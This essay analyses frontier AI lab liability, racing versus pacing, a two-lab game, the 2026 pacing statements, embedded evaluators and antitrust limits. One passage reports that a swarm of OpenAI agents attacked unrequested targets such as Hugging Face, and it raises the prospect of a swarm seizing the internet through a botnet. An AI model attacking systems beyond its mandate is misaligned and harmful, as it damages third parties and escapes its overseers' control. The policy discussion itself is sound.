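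Current American law makes such an award very difficult. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and most states allow them only for malicious or reckless conduct. A new statute could remove some of these obstacles, but the probability of a catastrophe would still be just as hard to estimate. The estimates for novel biological weapons in Anthropic's August report differed by a factor of 400, and damages based on them would differ by the same factor.

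When many labs contribute to a risk, the court also has to decide how much of it to assign to the defendant. In the earlier example of three developers who might each build a misaligned superintelligence, charging each only for the difference it made would leave over 90% of the risk uncharged. Shapley shares would cover all of it. Their artificial symmetry is less of a problem here than usual, because the aim is to price the whole risk rather than decide who deserves blame.

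Weil's approach also depends on a smaller serious accident happening before any catastrophe, because otherwise no court gets the chance to impose the punitive damages. Labs would also have a reason to hide minor accidents, so the proposal needs strict reporting rules and protection for staff who speak out.

### Harm that no court can repair

Liability influences a company only up to the amount it can lose. A lab with assets of $50 billion might have a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, and be able to reduce that chance to 0.9% for $1 billion. The precaution would be worth $5 billion to society, but it would save the lab only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, so a lab that cares only about money wouldn't pay for it. If five labs of this size shared the liability, they would have $250 billion to lose between them, and the precaution would save them $250 million, which is still less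 than the $1 billion it costs.

Executives may care even less about liability than this suggests. Shareholders can't lose more than they invested, and a chief executive who sold shares before the disaster may keep the proceeds. The law's financial threat is weakest for the largest possible harms, though most executives also have reasons other than money to avoid killing people.

Extinction is the extreme case because no victims or courts would remain. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards therefore adds nothing to a lab's existing reasons to avoid it. Punitive damages for smaller accidents can cover some of this risk, but only where such accidents happen first. Otherwise, governments have to act before the harm, by requiring licences, inspections or proof of safety, or by charging labs for risk as they create it. A tax on estimated risk would require the same uncertain figures as Weil's damages,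 but the state could collect it without waiting for an accident.

### When the contributors are states

A government that subsidises careless labs or refuses to regulate them may also contribute to a disaster, and other countries may be among the victims. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on state responsibility in 2001. Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, an injured state may pursue any of them, though it can't recover more than its total loss. Article 16 makes a state responsible for knowingly helping another to break international law. More often, several states commit separate wrongs whose effects combine. Each state is then responsible for its own wrong, but the articles give no formula for dividing the damage.

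In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states have a duty to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that this includes regulating private companies. A state that fails to do so, for instance by licensing or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act. The wrong lies in the lack of diligence, not in the emissions themselves. The court said that a state can be responsible even when many others contributed to the harm. An injured state can pursue one responsible state without pursuing them all, and scientists can estimate each country's contribution. To obtain compensation, however, the injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and its own loss.

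Dutch courts rejected the argument that a small contributor is not liable when the campaign group Urgenda sued the Netherlands over its emissions. According to passages quoted by the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, the government argued that Dutch emissions were minimal and that it could not solve the problem alone. The appeal judges replied in 2018 that if this were a defence, every state could use it and nobody would have an effective remedy. They also noted that causation mattered less because Urgenda wanted the court to order emission cuts, not award damages. In cases about AI too, orders to take precautions may therefore be a more realistic aim than compensation.

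A state could argue that the duty of due diligence applies to AI, since the duty is not limited to the climate. It would need to show that a particular government had failed to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable danger. Climate cases can draw on detailed treaties and decades of agreed science to show what precautions are reasonable, but AI has few such treaties and little agreed science. The opinion is also not binding. Even a state with a strong case might have no court to bring it to, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China has done so in general.

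## What a lab owes when its rivals do not stop

Until governments require precautions, each lab has to decide how careful to be while its rivals carry on. Besides racing or closing, it can pace, which means slowing but not stopping the growth of its models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

### Four answers

Perhaps a lab should hold back regardless of what its rivals do. People usually judge dangerous conduct this way. A haulage firm may not send out lorries with bad brakes just because other firms do. If a lab's next model would by itself expose people to a risk that nobody should impose on them, the lab ought to withhold it even if every rival releases something similar. The case is less clear when each model would be tolerable alone and the danger comes from how fast all the labs are moving. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's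 warning that a pause by one lab would change who is in front, and that everyone could end up less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

The philosopher Liam Murphy defended a less demanding view in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000). He argued that when many people who should help others don't, for instance in relieving poverty, the rest don't have to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. Suppose five equally rich labs ought to fund $1 billion of research on defences against engineered viruses, with a fair share of $200 million each. If three refuse, the other two still owe $200 million each, rather than the $500 million each it would take to fund all the research.

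In *The Life You Can Save* (2009), Peter Singer imagined ten children drowning in a shallow pond with ten adults nearby. Five adults each save a child, and the other five walk past. The rescuers can't leave the remaining children to drown on the grounds that they have done their share. If another $200 million would prevent a pandemic and a lab could easily afford it, the lab seems to be in the rescuers' position. This is a problem for Murphy's principle, though it does seem fair that shirkers can't increase what everybody else owes. The principle also limits only the duty to help, so a lab can't use it to justify relaxing the safeguards on its own model, which would create a danger.

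A lab can instead promise to restrain itself if others do. Anthropic made such an offer in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

Two labs that each promise to slow down once the other does can both keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises, so one of them has to slow down first. Suppose there are five labs. The first will slow down whatever the others do, the second will follow once one lab has slowed down, the third once two have, and so on. The first lab's decision then leads all five to slow down. If the first lab also waits for another to start, none of them slows down, even though each would be content to do so alongside the others. One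 lab's unconditional decision to slow down can therefore achieve far more than its own share of the risk would suggest.

Finally, a lab can keep competing while it works to make coordination possible. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, suggests four ways companies could do this: correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and create incentives to meet ethical and safety standards. The weakness of this answer is that a company can do a little of it for years without slowing down.

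A lab should keep its own models acceptably safe regardless of what its rivals do, and contribute at least its fair share to common projects. But whether it should slow down further, to reduce a danger that comes from the whole industry's speed, can more reasonably depend on what others do. Working for coordination is a small burden compared with a pause, so a lab can hardly ever be excused from it.

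### When competitive pressure is an excuse

A lab that cites competition may mean that restraint would achieve nothing, which is the replacement argument, or that restraint would require too great a sacrifice. The second claim is closer to the legal defence of duress. Under the American Model Penal Code, duress requires a threat of unlawful force, so the threat of losing money or a job isn't enough. The Code also denies the defence to people who recklessly put themselves in situations where such threats were likely.

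Moral excuses come in degrees. A company that a precaution would bankrupt has a better excuse for skipping it than one that would lose a few weeks of its lead. So whether competition excuses a lab depends on the particular precaution and what the lab would likely lose by taking it. Competition might excuse a lab for not pausing for a year, but it can't excuse hiding a worrying test result from regulators.

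Askell and colleagues give reasons to doubt that competitive pressure is always as great as companies think. A company that arrives second can learn from the leader's research and often knows more about the market and the regulations. Some studies find that these advantages outweigh those of being first. The further ahead the leader is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

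The labs also create some of the pressure themselves. Martin noted in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, which gave them a strong incentive not to slow down. A board that raises money by promising rapid growth can't treat its investors' impatience as outside its control.

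### A game with two labs

A simple game shows when a lab has a selfish reason to race and what would change it. All the figures are illustrations, not estimates. Two labs each decide whether to pace or race. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both pace, 18% if only one races and 25% if both race. If there is no catastrophe, they share a prize of 100. They split it equally if they make the same choice, but a lone racer takes 80 and leaves 20 for the other. If there is a catastrophe, each lab loses D, the amount of the damage that it counts as its own loss. A lab's payoff is:

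(1 − risk) × share of the prize − risk × D

| What the lab and its rival do | Risk | Lab's share | Payoff if D = 100 | Payoff if D = 200 | Payoff if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 5% | 50 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 27.5 |
| The lab races alone | 18% | 80 | 47.6 | 29.6 | −6.4 |
| The lab paces alone | 18% | 20 | −1.6 | −19.6 | −55.6 |
| Both race | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | −12.5 | −62.5 |

If D is 100, racing is better for a lab whatever its rival does. It gets 47.6 instead of 42.5 if the rival paces, and 12.5 instead of −1.6 if the rival races. Both labs therefore race and get 12.5 each, although each would get 42.5 if both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Martin thinks the companies see their situation as one.

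When D is 200, each lab prefers to pace if its rival paces and to race if its rival races, so its choice depends on how much it trusts its rival. A lab does better by pacing if it thinks its rival is more than about 47% likely to pace.

The two turning points follow from the formula:

- Pacing is the better reply to a rival that paces if 47.5 − 0.05D > 65.6 − 0.18D, which means D > 139.
- Pacing is the better reply to a rival that races if 16.4 − 0.18D > 37.5 − 0.25D, which means D > 301.

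So above about 301, a lab should pace whatever its rival does. A lab that fully weighed other people's lives would probably be well above this level, since a catastrophe could do harm worth far more than three times the whole industry's profits. In this game, then, a lab can use competitive pressure as an excuse only if it leaves most of the harm out of its calculation.

A lab could reply that the game assumes one lab pacing alone cuts the risk from 25% to 18%. If a careless rival alone in front were as dangerous as two labs racing, the risk would stay at 25%, and pacing alone would be a sacrifice that made no one safer, however large D was. Anthropic's founding theory implies something like this. Much of the disagreement between people who would stop regardless and people who would stop only with others is about how high the risk is when one lab paces alone.

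Whether a norm can hold without penalties in this game depends on D. If D is 100, each lab would break an agreement to pace even if it were certain that the other would keep it. If D is 200, each lab would keep the agreement as long as it expected the other to do so. A lab that says it would pace if its rivals did implies that its D is above 139, and we can check this by watching what it does when rivals slow down.

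Liability raises D, and raising it from 100 to 140 would be enough to make an agreement stable, so it doesn't have to reach 301. But liability can't add more to D than a company can pay. A fine for racing, which a lab pays whether or not a catastrophe follows, avoids this limit. If D is 100, a fine above 5.1 makes pacing the better reply to a rival that paces, and a fine above 14.1 makes it better whatever the rival does. Customers could have a similar effect if they preferred careful companies so strongly that a lone racer won only 60 of the prize instead of 80. Pacing would then be the better choice in every case, even with D at 100.

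These changes match the conditions that Askell and colleagues thought would favour cooperation: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that cooperates alone, small gains for one that doesn't reciprocate, and large shared losses if nobody cooperates.

These two labs choose only once, but real labs can watch each other and change course many times. Repeated choices make cooperation easier if a lab can quickly detect a rival's cheating and respond. They help much less if a lead of a few months could decide who controls the technology.

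### The 2026 statements on pacing

Employees of frontier labs, 1,171 in all, signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. It said that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. It also said that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

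The signers didn't ask their employers to slow down, and Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. But the statement made it public knowledge that people at rival companies had the same fear. John Schulman, chief scientist of the lab Thinking Machines, signed partly for this reason and said he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

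In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), giving two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it, since milder incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

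Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

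Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable now, if companies spend it on alignment.

According to Martin, leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within 24 hours. This shows that the labs can at least state a common aim quickly, but not that they had agreed on how much to slow down or who would check.

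In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has done the most that outsiders can see. It gave a team from METR, the non-profit evaluator, access to its offices and internal tools in October. It also delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve security and alignment. Lotz quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay and Anthropic's pause on releasing new advanced models make it harder for any equally rich lab to argue that competition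 rules out even a delay of weeks.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If a lab finished a new model every 90 days and stopped all work on capabilities during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 16%, and a 90-day wait would double it. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep using the previous model. The voluntary wait is therefore more useful for testing the rule than for slowing development.

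OpenAI has new safety requirements and costly monitoring of Astra. Altman also said in September that safety concerns would delay the sale of the company's shares to the public. The delay may relieve some of the pressure on the company, but it isn't a slowdown in research.

On 29 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord calls for four layers of protection. A company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the work. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord is voluntary, although Trump described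 it as morally binding.

In December the companies agreed to dates for keeping these promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each is to set up its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then.

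These are useful steps, and the same dates apply to all six companies, so none has to go first. But a company could meet every deadline without slowing its AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Whether calls for coordination replace restraint

Some critics think the labs talk about coordination to avoid slowing down. After Anthropic's offer in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). The six-week delay is evidence against the second claim, since Anthropic gave up time that its rivals could use, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has slowed down enough.

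Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues more carefully that by racing to build superintelligence while also competing on safety, Anthropic encourages others to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade because even Anthropic's safety standards are woefully inadequate. He also points out that Amodei admits a company in second place can still influence its rivals' safety. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without giving up its whole strategy.

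The July statement is open to a similar complaint. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, who have some power to slow their own companies but asked the government to act. A tool for pacing the whole industry would do much more good than a short delay at one company, but these signatories could have asked for the tool and offered a delay as well.

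OpenAI argued in June that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI innovation and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). This is a good reason not to let one company set the pace for everyone. But until governments act, each company is already deciding its own pace, so the argument gives a company little reason not to slow down.

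The vaguer a company's conditional offer is, the easier it is to avoid keeping. Anthropic says that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. A lab that is serious about coordination could publish its own answers, naming the rivals whose agreement it needs and the evidence it would accept from them. It could also take the steps that would be worthwhile even if nobody else agreed.

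### What evaluators can verify

A lab can reasonably say that it won't slow down based only on a rival's promise to do the same. Embedded evaluators weaken this excuse by making such promises easier to check. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. An outside tester who sees only the finished model can't tell whether the company skipped a step or has already started on the next model. Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

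Verification can change a lab's decision even when it is imperfect. Suppose that D is 200 in the two-lab game, and a lab thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival is pacing. This is below the 47% needed to make pacing the better choice, so the lab races. Evaluators inside the rival then report that it is pacing. If they would report this for 90% of labs that were pacing and 20% of labs that were secretly racing, the chance that the rival is pacing rises to 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. The lab now does better by pacing. But if D were 100, even perfect verification would make no difference, because the lab would race anyway.

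Anthropic's experience shows some of the practical problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company kept the right to require some redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

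That reason is awkward but sensible, since the details that would best reassure a rival might also help it race. Rivals would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions without seeing the evidence. They have some reason to, because METR has not simply endorsed the company's view. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

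Funding also complicates evaluators' independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm that supplies another of its evaluation teams, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. No standards have yet been agreed for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

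As evaluators become available, we can ask more of each lab. A company that refuses to admit them has less right to complain that nobody can verify a slowdown, and it gives its rivals more reason to distrust it. Admitting evaluators doesn't shift the blame to them if something goes wrong, and Anthropic acknowledges that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility.

### What antitrust law allows

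Even labs that trust each other may not be legally free to agree to a pause. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause could look like one.

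Felstead shows that the legal risk depends on how the pause is designed. He discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which pause work on similar models until researchers have dealt with the danger. If each lab decides for itself to pause, under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the labs sign a contract to pause, the risk is much greater. If each lab has a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still holds back another's products.

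The features that make a pause reliable, such as firm commitments, notification and penalties for cheating, also make it easier to prove that the labs had an agreement. A safety justification might not protect them from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. AI could be different because the people at risk are mostly not the labs' customers, but a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

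Public calls for a slowdown, such as those the labs' leaders made in September, carry less legal risk than a contract. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that alleging parallel conduct by competitors isn't enough to bring an antitrust conspiracy claim without other signs of an agreement. But when a lab offers to slow down if others do, and they accept, that is closer to an agreement than a lab's decision to slow down alone.

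The law therefore gives labs an excuse for not signing a pause agreement, but a much weaker one for doing nothing. Each lab can, on its own, delay its models and admit evaluators. Competitors can also generally lobby together for a law, because American courts protect joint lobbying. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes several forms of cooperation that don't limit output, such as testing each other's models and reporting accidents to one another. Some of these could raise concerns about sharing commercial secrets, so labs would still need legal advice.

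Clear guidance from regulators would reduce the uncertainty. A law requiring every lab to stop at a specified danger level would practically remove the problem, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring. Felstead opposes a general exemption, which competitors could use as cover for ordinary collusion.

### What governments owe

A government can fine labs for racing and force them to admit inspectors, which no lab can do to its rivals. A government therefore has a stronger duty to act than any one company, and less excuse for waiting. If it leaves labs to regulate themselves, each careful company bears burdens that its rivals can avoid.

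*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, and that the vice president praised this approach when the administration announced the Accord. But the administration has shown that it can hold back individual models. Fortune reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. Slowing companies one at a time, with few published rules, puts each in the position of a lab that slows down alone. A general rule would spread the burden across companies and let them plan for it.

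Legislation is now more likely, though still uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders have supported a bill, but the White House may resist. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states can exceed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability, and that courts should divide responsibility according to fault.

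States have rivals too, and could argue that slowing their labs would only help another country. This argument has the same limits as when companies make it. A government can require careful testing at home without waiting for a treaty, and Amodei's plan allows democracies to coordinate among themselves before China agrees to anything. He also wants to keep restricting exports of AI chips to China, which might preserve enough of a lead to allow a slowdown. In September the United States and China took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would let each government warn the other about a dangerous system before both had made the same mistake, though it would not slow development.
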